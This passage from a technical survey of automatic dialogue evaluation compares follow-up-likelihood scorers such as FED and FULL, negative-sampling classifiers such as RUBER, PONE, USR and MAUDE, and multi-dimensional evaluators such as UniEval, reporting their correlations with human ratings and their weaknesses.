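This is a version of pointwise mutual information. It measures how strongly the context and the response are associated when the follow-up comes after them, and it partly corrects for conversations that are easy to predict. The average correlation over the eight single-response qualities rose from 0.147 to 0.239, and the correlation for interest rose from 0.325 to 0.482, but the correlation for relevance fell from 0.134 to 0.128. Changing the scorer did not fix relevance, so Mehri and Eskenazi's explanation may still be right. However, the new scorer still had no positive follow-ups for relevance, and the ratings were the same. Fine-tuning DialoGPT on conversations from elsewhere,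 which Mehri and Eskenazi proposed but did not try, would have been a more direct test.

### FULL: five complaints

De Bruyn and colleagues simplified the method. Their evaluator, FULL (Follow-Up Log-Likelihood), scores only overall quality. It computes the log-likelihood of each of five follow-ups alone, given the conversation, and adds up the results. Two of the follow-ups are "What are you trying to say?" and "Not really relevant here", and the other three call the chatbot confusing, boring or uninterested. All five are complaints, so a high sum indicates a poor response.

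De Bruyn and colleagues compared several sizes of GPT-2, DialoGPT and Facebook's chatbot Blender on the FED data. They chose the 400-million-parameter Blender because the 3-billion-parameter version was hardly better. They then tested 63 follow-ups from FED one at a time and ranked them by their correlations with overall quality, both for single responses and for whole conversations. After removing near-duplicates, they kept the top five, an arbitrary cutoff.

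FULL had a correlation of 0.51 for single responses and 0.69 for whole conversations. FED's correlations were 0.209 and 0.443 in its original results, and 0.09 and 0.32 in Yeh and colleagues' comparison, so FULL's gain is large against the original results and even larger against the comparison. De Bruyn and colleagues chose the model and the follow-ups on the same data they used for the final test, which makes the result look better than it would on new conversations. The choice of follow-ups probably accounts for only a small part of the gain, because even the average negative follow-up reached 0.39 on single responses. The choice of Blender as the model may matter more, but only a test on other conversations could show whether it does.

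The follow-up "Not really relevant here" had the highest correlation on single responses, 0.48. This fits poorly with the Reddit explanation, since Blender also learned from Reddit before its developers fine-tuned it on other conversations. It doesn't refute the explanation, because the 0.48 is a correlation with overall quality, not with ratings of relevance. De Bruyn and colleagues found in early experiments that follow-ups written for one quality often correlated better with an unrelated one. So the likelihood of a complaint about relevance may measure whether the response was bad in any way.

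Positive follow-ups did worse, with an average correlation of 0.24 on single responses. More surprisingly, most of them behaved like the complaints. The higher the probability Blender assigned to "I like you!" or "You have a good point", the lower the human rating tended to be. The cinema question in the invented example suggests a possible reason. A good response gives the user something specific to answer, which makes any stock remark less probable, whether kind or unkind. If so, adding the likelihoods of the positive follow-ups, as FED does, can make its score less accurate.

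*Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022) also found that FED scores based on only negative follow-ups agreed somewhat with human ratings, again except on fluency. The raters barely agreed with each other on fluency, possibly because all the chatbots in the study wrote fluently.

### Scoring the answers of large language models

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) applies this kind of scoring to chatbots built on large language models, which mostly answer questions and carry out tasks. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 takes the place of the user. The method uses 60 follow-ups, ten positive and ten negative for each of three aspects of helpfulness: understanding, engagingness and following instructions. The score for each aspect is the average log-likelihood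 of the positive follow-ups minus that of the negative ones. Averaging over follow-ups keeps a larger set from dominating the score, but long follow-ups can still weigh more.

The main test used eight collections of preference data, in which each item has a prompt and two answers, one of which annotators preferred. An evaluator is correct if it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the average accuracies with Llama 3:

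| What the score uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 60 follow-ups | 66.4% |
| The 30 negative follow-ups | 57.5% |
| The 30 positive follow-ups | 54.7% |
| "What are you trying to say?" | 66.6% |
| "This isn't what I requested." | 62.0% |
| "Thanks for sticking to the guidelines I provided." | 59.5% |
| "That answer wasn't very engaging." | 56.6% |
| Log-probability of the answer itself | 56.3% |

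On average, the full set of follow-ups did about ten percentage points better than the likelihood of the answer. It was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 65.7%, but well behind ArmoRM, an evaluator trained on about a million annotated pairs, at 76.3%. The follow-ups' results ranged from 55.7% on one collection to 90.5% on an easy set of chat answers. With Qwen2-7B as the user, the average was 63.6%.

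The results depend heavily on which follow-ups are used. A single complaint did as well as all 60 follow-ups and much better than the 30 complaints it belongs to, so some of the others must have pushed the score in the wrong direction. The paper chose this complaint after testing it on the same eight collections, so its lead over the full set means little. But FULL's selection also includes "What are you trying to say?", which De Bruyn and colleagues had chosen using another model and casual conversation, so pure luck is less likely. The full set did better on four collections with numerical ratings, where its Pearson correlation averaged 0.43, compared with 0.37 for the single complaint with its sign reversed.

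Unlike FULL, this evaluator needs its positive follow-ups, most likely because some responses make all follow-ups more probable or all of them less probable. Subtracting the likelihood of one set from that of the other removes this shared change. FULL works without positive follow-ups, but its five complaints had already been selected, whereas the 30 here had not.

The paper also uses the scores to train models, which carries its own risks. Llama 3 wrote several answers to each prompt, and the evaluator picked the best and the worst. Training then made the best answers more likely relative to the worst. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, Llama 3's length-corrected win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. Qwen2's win rate fell by about one point. On FLASK, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 5, Llama 3's average fell from 3.76 to 3.72 and its conciseness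 rating fell from 3.69 to 3.23.

Results improved when the evaluator's language model first learned from 100,000 written critiques, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded as remarks from a user. Its accuracy rose to 71.0%, and both trained models reached win rates of about 34%. However, this version of the method relies on outside feedback.

### Simulated users and real ones

Llama 3's instruction-tuned version was trained to be an assistant, and later research casts doubt on how well such models can play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several models predict what users actually write to ChatGPT. The same Llama 3 model had a perplexity of 26.2 on these messages, compared with 5.6 for UserLM-8b, which was trained from Llama 3's base model on the user's side of other ChatGPT conversations. On a second collection, which UserLM-8b had not been trained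 on, the figures were 40.3 and 14.9. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which instruction-tuned models wrote user messages that were too predictable, cooperative and well structured.

Follow-up scores from such models may still be useful, because an evaluator only has to rank responses correctly, and a model can do that even if it overestimates or underestimates the probability of every complaint. A model like UserLM-8b might rank them better, but Naous and colleagues tested it as a simulated user, not as an evaluator. They also point out that users typically leave when they have finished, without giving any explicit feedback, which is a problem for the original idea.

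Other researchers now use real users' follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of the feedback in these follow-ups helped models with short, human-designed questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, reverse the calculation. They take the user's actual next message and measure how much it changes the probability of the response, token by token:

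signal = log p(token | context, next message, earlier tokens) − log p(token | context, earlier tokens).

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the superfluous words. Training then makes those words less probable even without the complaint.

The signal is formally linked to FED. By Bayes' rule, its sum over a response equals log p(next message | context, response) − log p(next message | context), which is how much the response raises the message's log probability. Taken literally, this would reward responses that provoke complaints, since a complaint is more probable after a bad response. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this in practice by prompting the model to use the message as guidance for its answer. They derive the link under a simplified model in which users tend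 to send messages that go with a high reward, and they call its assumptions idealised.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for feedback, a filter that keeps only about 3% of the original conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With 14,000 unfiltered conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Many real follow-ups contain no information about the previous response. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero for every token of the email.

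## Classifiers trained on responses taken from other conversations

The simplest bad examples for training a classifier are real responses from other conversations, which researchers call random negatives. If someone suggests a movie, the good example might be "Great, which one?" and the random negative "The pharmacy closes at six." Nobody has to rate the responses, so the training data can run to millions of examples.

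*The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015) had already used this scheme to test chatbots that choose their replies from a list. Each item has a context, a response, and a flag that marks the response as the real one or a random one.

### RUBER

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an evaluator that blends two scores. One comes from a classifier that compares the response with the context, which is a single turn, and the other from comparing the response with a reference.

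The classifier turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. One recurrent neural network reads the turn from left to right and another from right to left, and their combined final states represent the turn. This gives a vector **q** for the context and a vector **r** for the response. The classifier then computes **q**ᵀM**r**, a number that measures how well the two match. RUBER learns the matrix M from real and random responses, whereas ADEM, which has a similar term, learns it from human ratings. Finally, a small neural network takes **q**, **r** and the matching number and produces a score s between 0 and 1.

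During training, the classifier scores a real response and a random one for the same context, and a ranking loss compares the two scores:

loss = max(0, Δ − s(real) + s(random)).

Δ is the margin by which the real response's score should exceed the random one's. With a margin of 0.5, if the real response scores 0.6 and the random one 0.4, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3, and training adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second. Once the scores reach 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is 0 and this pair has no further effect. Scores of 0.95 and 0.4 would also give a loss of 0, as would 0.6 and 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 0.5 means little on its own.

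The reference part needs no training. For each position in the word vectors, it takes the largest and the smallest value among the words of a turn. A two-word turn with the vectors (0.2, −0.5) and (0.7, 0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5). The score is the cosine similarity between the response's vector and the reference's, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

RUBER rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and then combines them. Tao and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. If the classifier gives 0.9 and the reference part gives 0.4, taking the smaller score gives 0.4, taking the larger gives 0.9, the arithmetic mean is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

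They trained RUBER on about 1.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum. Nine volunteers rated responses from two chatbots, one that retrieved stored replies and one that wrote its own. These are the Spearman correlations with their ratings:

| | Retrieved replies | Written replies |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Reference part alone | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Classifier alone | 0.43 | 0.42 |
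| Blend, larger score | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Blend, arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Average agreement between raters | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The classifier accounted for most of RUBER's correlation with human ratings, and the comparison with the reference added a little. When Tao and colleagues applied RUBER to 150 pairs from another Chinese forum, Baidu Tieba, without retraining it, the classifier's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The best combination of the classifier and reference scores reached 0.35 there. The classifier therefore lost about 40% of its correlation by moving from one forum to another, though Tao and colleagues call the loss slight.

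### BERT-RUBER

RUBER's word vectors are fixed, so "bank" has the same vector in a conversation about money as in one about rivers. Ghazarian, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, replaced them with vectors from BERT, which depend on the surrounding words. Because BERT has already read each word in context, they also tried removing the recurrent networks and simply taking the largest value at each position, which is known as max pooling. Their third change was to replace the ranking loss with cross-entropy. For one real and one random response, it is

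loss = −log s(real) − log(1 − s(random)).

For scores of 0.8 and 0.2, this loss is 0.45, whereas the ranking loss in the example above was 0. Cross-entropy approaches 0 only as the scores approach 1 and 0, so training keeps pushing them towards those values.

Ghazarian and colleagues trained these versions on DailyDialog and tested them on 300 responses from a chatbot, each rated by three crowdworkers:

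| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| RUBER's classifier | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| With BERT vectors | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| With BERT vectors and max pooling | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| With BERT vectors, max pooling and cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The same, blended with a reference score | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The version with all three changes is usually called BERT-RUBER. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it was the best of twelve combinations tested on the same 300 responses. Cross-entropy raised the Pearson correlation only with max pooling. It lowered the correlation from 0.38 to 0.29 when used with the recurrent networks and BERT vectors.

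The reference score helped RUBER on Douban but hurt it here. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that differences in data or language may explain this, but they do not settle the question. Pang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a good response need not resemble the reference, a problem that also affects BLEU.

The results for the different blends fit this explanation. Taking the smaller of the two scores penalises every good response that differs from the reference, and it reduced the Pearson correlation to 0.05. Taking the larger score, the most lenient blend, gave the 0.49 in the table. Blending also lowered the correlation of RUBER's original classifier, from 0.28 to 0.22 at best, so BERT isn't the cause. But the explanation should apply to Douban as well, so it is still unclear why references helped there.

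### What random negatives teach a classifier

Most random negatives are too easy to reject. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato et al., 2020) gives the example of "I play tennis" as a reply to "Do you have a car?" Nothing in the reply relates to cars, so a program can reject it without understanding either sentence.

Sato and colleagues wrote 1,019 multiple-choice questions, each with a context, one correct response and three false ones. They tested a simple program that chose the response whose words best matched those of the context. With random false responses, it was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With false responses that shared content words with the correct one, it was right 46.1% of the time. A classifier trained on random false responses can therefore do well by treating any response that shares topic words with the context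 as probably real.

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, found signs that a BERT classifier trained on random negatives relied on this shortcut of judging responses by their topic. It classified 89.3% of responses correctly when the bad ones were random, but only 77.8% when people had written the bad ones to match the conversation's topic. Real chatbots usually stay on topic, so they more often make mistakes that random negatives don't cover, such as giving the wrong time or taking the wrong speaker's point of view.

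In Pang and colleagues' study, the BERT version of RUBER gave the garbled response about a margin card 0.97, while people rated it 0.20. The shortcut probably explains the high score, since the response's words about business and travel suited the context. The training data may have contributed in another way, because every random negative is a sentence that a person wrote. The classifier was therefore never trained on garbled responses labelled as bad, and its training did little to make it penalise them.

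Topic words can't explain every such error. *PONE* (Lan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in which a chatbot answers "Tell me a little bit about yourself please" with "Ok, thank you very much". People rated the reply 0.20, and BERT-RUBER scored it 0.99. The two turns have no topic in common. Perhaps polite requests and thanks often occur together in DailyDialog, and the classifier learned that equally superficial association. Both examples come from developers of competing evaluators, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

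The other problem with random negatives is that some of them are good responses. Sato and colleagues point out that "I don't know" turns up often in random draws, and it is an acceptable reply in many contexts. Training then penalises the classifier for accepting it.

An experiment with people suggests how often random responses are plausible. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) asked participants to pick the real reply from a set that also contained four random ones. Crowdworkers succeeded 66% of the time with film dialogue and 74% with Twitter conversations. Eight volunteers from a computer science department reached 70% and 88%. If random replies were nearly always absurd, careful readers should rarely choose one. Not every mistake means that a random reply was acceptable, though, because the real line from a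 film can seem odd without the picture.

Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, measured how much the choice of training examples matters in practice. They trained the same BERT classifier on different examples and had it choose among several responses that Amazon's dialogue system had produced for the same context. This is how often its first choice was appropriate:

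| Training examples | Appropriate first choice |
|---|---|
| Random negatives | 48.8% |
| Real responses similar to the correct one, as negatives | 53.3% |
| Chatbot responses that annotators judged inappropriate, as negatives | 62.8% |
| The same, with several good responses per context | 65.9% |

About a third of the responses in the test set were appropriate, so 48.8% is not a strong result. The annotated negatives helped a great deal, but the experiment can't show which of their differences from random negatives mattered most. They were harder, they were correctly labelled, and they came from the same dialogue system as the test responses.

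### PONE

PONE aims to improve both the negative and the positive training examples without paying annotators. It uses a classifier much like BERT-RUBER's but changes the training data in three ways.

For harder negatives, PONE draws a set of candidates at random and uses BERT vectors to measure how similar each one is to the real response. It then picks candidates with the probability

p(candidate i) = exp(simᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(simⱼ / t).

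Lowering the temperature t makes PONE more likely to pick the candidates with higher similarity. Given two candidates with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, it picks the more similar one 55% of the time at t = 1 and 88% of the time at t = 0.1. Lan and colleagues got the best results with t between 0.05 and 0.1.

PONE also adds five positive examples per context, since each context otherwise has one good response and many bad ones. A chatbot writes them, or a program edits the real response, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. Some are poor, so PONE uses a label filter, in which the classifier trains on all the examples, relabels the generated positives according to its own scores, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing.

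Lan and colleagues compared PONE with BERT-RUBER in four tests, each with 100 responses from a chatbot. They give the average gain as 13.18%. That figure matches the average difference between the correlations, so it means a rise of 0.13, not a rise of 13% relative to BERT-RUBER. The Spearman correlations, averaged over the four tests, show what each change contributed:

| | Average Spearman |
|---|---|
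| BERT-RUBER | 0.37 |
| Harder negatives only | 0.43 |
| Extra positives only | 0.48 |
| Extra positives and label filter | 0.45 |
| PONE, with all three | 0.50 |

The extra positives helped more than the harder negatives. One reason may be that a chatbot wrote the positives, so the training data included the kind of machine-written text the classifier later had to score. With so few responses per test, chance could explain the smaller differences, including the apparent harm from the label filter, which comes almost entirely from one test. When the context had several turns, the gains over BERT-RUBER were smaller, at 0.04 and 0.06 for two chatbots.

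Harder negatives resemble the real response more closely, so they are also more likely to be acceptable responses, as PONE's own examples show. For the real response "I'm an engineer at IBM", a random negative was about a heavy smoker, while PONE's negative was "I used to work as a teacher". PONE's negative is more useful, but it would also be a sensible answer to many questions about someone's job.

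Other methods face the same trade-off. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022) describes a common one, in which a search program finds responses that share words with the context and uses the top results, except the real response, as negatives. When Gupta and colleagues added such negatives to random ones, the classifier's Spearman correlation with 1,500 human ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.35. They warn that a better search program would also find more responses that are acceptable.

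According to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025), methods for making negatives harder still label some appropriate responses as negatives, and several evaluators now try to detect and remove these. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar shift in search engine research, from finding hard negatives to avoiding wrongly labelled ones. Small classifiers are still in use, sometimes as one component of a larger evaluator. *DRE* (2025), for example, combines a large language model with a small classifier trained on deliberately difficult negatives.

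### USR

RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE each give a response a single overall score. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which is based on RoBERTa, instead measures several qualities separately and then combines them. Mehri and Eskenazi tested it on Topical-Chat, where each response can draw on a fact about the topic, and on PersonaChat, where it can draw on a short description of the speaker.

USR has three components:

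- **A masked language model** for understandability and naturalness. RoBERTa first learns from conversations in the collection. It then hides each word of the response in turn, predicts it from the context and the other words, and adds up the log-likelihoods of the actual words. The sum isn't divided by length, so longer responses tend to look less likely.
- **A context classifier** for relevance. It receives the conversation and the fact, and learns to tell the real response from a random one.
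- **A fact classifier** for the use of facts. Its training is the same, but it receives only the fact and the response. A response that simply repeats the fact should do well, which makes copying an obvious way to fool it.

Mehri and Eskenazi also use the context classifier to judge whether a response is interesting. They argue that a generic reply such as "I don't know" appears in the training data both as a real response and as a random negative, so the classifier learns to score it at about 0.5, below a specific and relevant reply. The labelling problem is useful here because it lowers the scores of dull replies. In theory, such a classifier estimates how much more common a response is in this context than elsewhere. But an irrelevant reply should score close to 0, so "I don't know" would still score higher than a clumsy attempt at an answer. The classifier's scores had a Spearman correlation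 with ratings of interest of 0.49 on Topical-Chat and 0.26 on PersonaChat.

USR combines its scores for five qualities of a response into an overall rating using a regression. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted the regression to human ratings to learn how much each quality contributes to the overall rating, then replaced the human ratings of the five qualities with USR's automatic scores. Developers can change the weights, for instance if they care more about naturalness than about interest. The language model and classifiers are trained without human ratings, but the regression depends on them, even though Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised.

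For the test, three raters scored each response. These are the Spearman correlations with overall quality:

| | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR, the best reference-based score | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Masked language model | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Context classifier | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Fact classifier | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Average agreement between raters | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Combining the scores clearly helped on Topical-Chat, but on PersonaChat the context classifier alone did slightly better than the combined score. The correlation of 0.48 that the paper's summary reports for USR on PersonaChat is the classifier's.

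At system level, USR's Spearman correlation was 1.0 on both collections, so it ranked the systems in the same order as the raters. But Topical-Chat had only five systems and PersonaChat only four, counting the people who wrote new responses for the study as one system in each. A random ranking of four systems has a one in 24 chance of matching the raters' order. Four of the five Topical-Chat systems were the same chatbot with different settings for choosing words.

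The human-written responses also made the turn-level test easier. They averaged 4.80 out of 5 on both collections, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 2.29 to 2.76 on Topical-Chat and from 2.98 to 3.47 on PersonaChat. An evaluator could get a fair correlation just by recognising which responses people had written.

Mehri and Eskenazi nevertheless argue against training a classifier to tell human responses from machine-written ones. An earlier evaluator was trained this way, and they object that this treats every human response as perfect and every machine-written one as flawed. Their ratings support the objection about human responses, since the original ones averaged 4.25 and 4.36, well below the new ones. A similar objection applies to USR's own classifiers, whose training assumes that every real response is good and every random one is bad.

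## Classifiers trained on damaged, machine-written and unpopular responses

A classifier trained only on random negatives has almost no training examples of garbled sentences, or of dull responses that fit the context. To supply such examples, researchers have shuffled or removed words in real responses, had chatbots write bad responses, and collected forum comments that got few votes or replies. The choice of negatives largely determines which faults the evaluator can detect.

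### Shuffled, missing and repeated words

*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) describes MAUDE, an evaluator trained on both damaged and misplaced responses. MAUDE encodes each turn separately with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compresses the result to a vector of 300 numbers. A recurrent network then reads the vectors of the context's turns in order, so that it can learn how turns usually follow one another. Max pooling and a learned matrix reduce the network's output to one context vector, **c**. The classifier takes **c**, the response's vector **h**, their difference and their element-by-element product, and computes a score between 0 and 1.

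Sinha and colleagues tested whether turns follow regular patterns by checking if BERT's encodings of neighbouring turns reflected how far into a conversation they came. The encodings formed clear groups in conversations with a practical goal, but much less clear ones in casual chat, which MAUDE was trained on.

The training method is noise-contrastive estimation, in which a classifier learns to tell real data from artificial "noise". The loss is BERT-RUBER's cross-entropy, except that the term for the random response becomes an average over several kinds of negative example. The negatives fall into two groups:

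- **Syntactic negatives** are real responses with their words shuffled, some words removed, or some words repeated.
- **Semantic negatives** are intact responses to something else. They include random turns from other conversations, responses that an older neural chatbot wrote for other contexts, and paraphrases of other responses, which the team made by translating them into another language and back.

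A paraphrase of the correct response counts as a positive example. This should keep the classifier from treating traces of translation as a fault.

Sinha and colleagues also trained MAUDE on each group of negatives separately. These are its average scores on PersonaChat conversations outside the training data:

| Response | Semantic negatives only | Syntactic negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
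| Real response | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Random turn | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot's response to another context | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Words removed | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Words shuffled | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Words repeated | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

After training on syntactic negatives alone, MAUDE scored a random turn almost as high as the real response. A classifier can detect a shuffled sentence without the context, so this training doesn't require it to use the context. Training on semantic negatives alone caused a milder problem. MAUDE barely lowered its scores for missing words but did lower them for repeated ones, perhaps because some of the chatbot's responses in the training data were repetitive.

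Training on both groups covers both kinds of fault, but for every kind of bad response in the table, it leaves a smaller gap to the real response than training on the matching group alone does. For random turns, the gap is 0.29 instead of 0.40.

MAUDE also seems to score responses partly by who wrote them. The fully trained version gave the older chatbot's responses to the actual context an average of 0.60, slightly less than the 0.62 it gave random human turns. The chatbot's responses had appeared in training only as negative examples, so its style had become a sign of a bad response.

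Sinha and colleagues compared MAUDE's scores, averaged over each conversation, with human ratings of conversations that another group had collected with 28 versions of a chatbot. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.24 over eight qualities, compared with 0.23 for a simpler version without the recurrent network, so modelling the order of turns added little. The correlation was 0.73 for how inquisitive the chatbot was and −0.04 for whether it avoided repetition. They had trained MAUDE on words repeated within a response, but not on chatbots that repeat whole turns, and they show a conversation in which it missed this kind of repetition.

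Training classifiers on damaged text is less useful for evaluating better chatbots, which seldom scramble their words. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, argue that such damage does not resemble the incoherence of advanced chatbots, so they instead alter a formal representation of a conversation's meaning. Their classifier could also recognise conversations damaged in the older ways, but classifiers trained on those conversations could not recognise the ones made with DEAM's method.

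### A separate classifier for garbled text: USL-H

In *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020) borrowed MAUDE's shuffling, dropping and repeating to train a classifier that predicts only whether a response is understandable. Their evaluator, USL-H, combines this classifier with a second that predicts whether the response makes sense in context and a third component for another quality, such as specificity.

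The understandability classifier takes only the response as input. Its negative examples are damaged turns, and its positive examples are real turns, some with the final punctuation or the stop words (common words such as "the" and "to") removed. Phy and colleagues include these altered turns as positives because people often leave out punctuation and stop words in conversation. But the rules can produce odd labels. Removing the stop words from "I want to go to the movies" might leave "want go movies", which is labelled valid, while randomly dropping one word might leave "I want to go to movies", which is labelled invalid.

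The second classifier learns from random negatives. The component for specificity is a masked language model like USR's, except that it sees only the response and that less probable words raise the score. USL-H thus rewards improbability here, whereas Pang and colleagues' fluency score penalises it. With U for understandability, S for sense and L for the further quality, all between 0 and 1, the combined score is

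score = α₁U + α₂S + α₃SL.

The weights α add up to 1. Because L counts only in proportion to S, an unusual word earns little credit in a response that makes no sense. Here are three responses to John's movie proposal, with equal weights and invented scores:

| Response | U | S | L | Plain average | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, okay. | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lima is in Peru. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
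| Movie see a go. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The formula handles the irrelevant response well and the garbled one badly. An earlier version multiplied S and SL by U, which would have given "Movie see a go" a score of 0.04. Phy and colleagues dropped the multiplication because one mistake by the understandability classifier would override the other scores, and they assumed that a response that isn't understandable would get a low S anyway. That assumption is risky for a classifier trained on random negatives. When trained only on semantic negatives, MAUDE gave responses with missing words 0.73, not far below the 0.79 it gave intact ones.

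Four volunteers rated 250 responses from four chatbots and from people. The understandability classifier's scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.26 with their understandability ratings, compared with an average agreement of 0.45 among the volunteers. The classifier did catch rambling, repetitive sentences to which a language model assigned high likelihood. For overall quality, the sense classifier alone reached a correlation of 0.69, and the full USL-H metric reached at most 0.70, using weights derived from the same volunteers' ratings. Overall quality apparently depended mostly on whether a response made sense, so detecting garbled text added little.

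### Different faults for different qualities: UniEval

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, use a single model for all qualities and change the question. Their evaluator, UniEval, is a version of the language model T5 that answers questions such as "Is this a natural response in the dialogue?" The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

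If T5 assigns a probability of 0.3 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the score is 0.75. UniEval first trained on about 185,000 examples from existing tasks, such as answering questions about a text or judging whether one statement follows from another. It then learned each quality from 30,000 examples, half good and half bad, that programs had made from Topical-Chat:

| Quality | Good examples | Bad examples |
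|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Real responses | Real responses with a short stretch of words repeated, deleted or shuffled |
| Coherence | Real responses | Real responses from other conversations |
| Engagingness | Real responses | Responses that DialoGPT wrote after seeing only one sentence |
| Use of the supplied facts | A reworded sentence from the facts | A sentence from another conversation's facts |

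The program damaged one response about films by copying a stretch that begins "the most notable being han solo" and inserting the copy in the middle of the next sentence. In a conversation about the White House, its first phone number and its floppy disks, DialoGPT gave a dull response, "i'm so glad i'm not the only one who thinks this", which would suit thousands of conversations.

Zhong and colleagues admit that some labels are wrong, since deleting an unimportant phrase may leave a fluent text. The good examples for using facts are reworded facts rather than replies, so the classifier learns to reward a response that just recites a fact.

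UniEval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of Topical-Chat responses across the four qualities, compared with 0.40 for USR. Without the preliminary training on other tasks, UniEval's average was 0.51, so this training accounts for over a third of its lead over USR.

Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one quality at a time. The naturalness version was trained on damaged responses but not misplaced ones, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with ratings of coherence. MAUDE, after similar training, failed to detect random turns. The results probably differ because the test material did. A random turn is a well-written sentence in the wrong place, whereas a real chatbot's incoherent responses are often clumsy as well, so a detector of clumsiness can rank them fairly well. UniEval's preliminary training may also have helped. Training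 on one quality did not always carry over to another. For example, the version for using facts had a correlation of only 0.12 with coherence ratings.

UniEval scores a response's engagingness by adding up the scores of its sentences, which gives longer responses an advantage. Later tests with deliberately bad responses found other weaknesses, mostly in types of conversation UniEval was not trained on.

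### Telling machines from people

Another approach is to label every human response as good and every chatbot response as bad. The chatbot's responses already contain faults, so no one has to invent them.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a classifier to distinguish people's replies from those of the model behind Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. It was right 62.5% of the time. It gave higher scores to longer replies, even incoherent ones, and to less common words, such as "Ya" instead of "Yes". The model did write too many short, stock replies, so the classifier had detected a real weakness, but it had learned to reward length and rare words. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would give better ratings to a chatbot that fooled the classifier more often.

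Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, turned the idea into a score for whole chatbots. Adversarial success is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy. It is 0 if the classifier always spots the machine and 0.5 if it can only guess. A useless classifier would also produce 0.5, so Li and colleagues devised four checks with known answers:

| Labelled as human | Labelled as machine | Correct result |
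|---|---|---|
| Human conversations | Human conversations | 0.5 |
| Machine conversations | Machine conversations | 0.5 |
| Human conversations | Random human turns put together | 0 |
| Human conversations | The same, with each response replaced by the turn after it | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance from the correct results. Li and colleagues' main classifier, a neural network that first encodes each turn and then the sequence of turns, had an error of 0.193. The best of the four they tried had 0.152. These errors are large, given that random guessing would have an error of only 0.25: it would get 0.5 on every check, which is correct for the first two and off by 0.5 for the others. If the main classifier had no error on the first two checks, it was wrong about 39% of the time on the other two.

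The scores also depended heavily on how a chatbot chose its words. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next word. With beam search, it keeps several partial responses and ends up with one that is highly probable as a whole. With sampling, it draws each word at random according to its probability. Li and colleagues tested the same type of chatbot with all three:

| Word choice | Adversarial success | Accuracy at telling its responses from random human ones |
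|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy | 0.049 | 0.945 |
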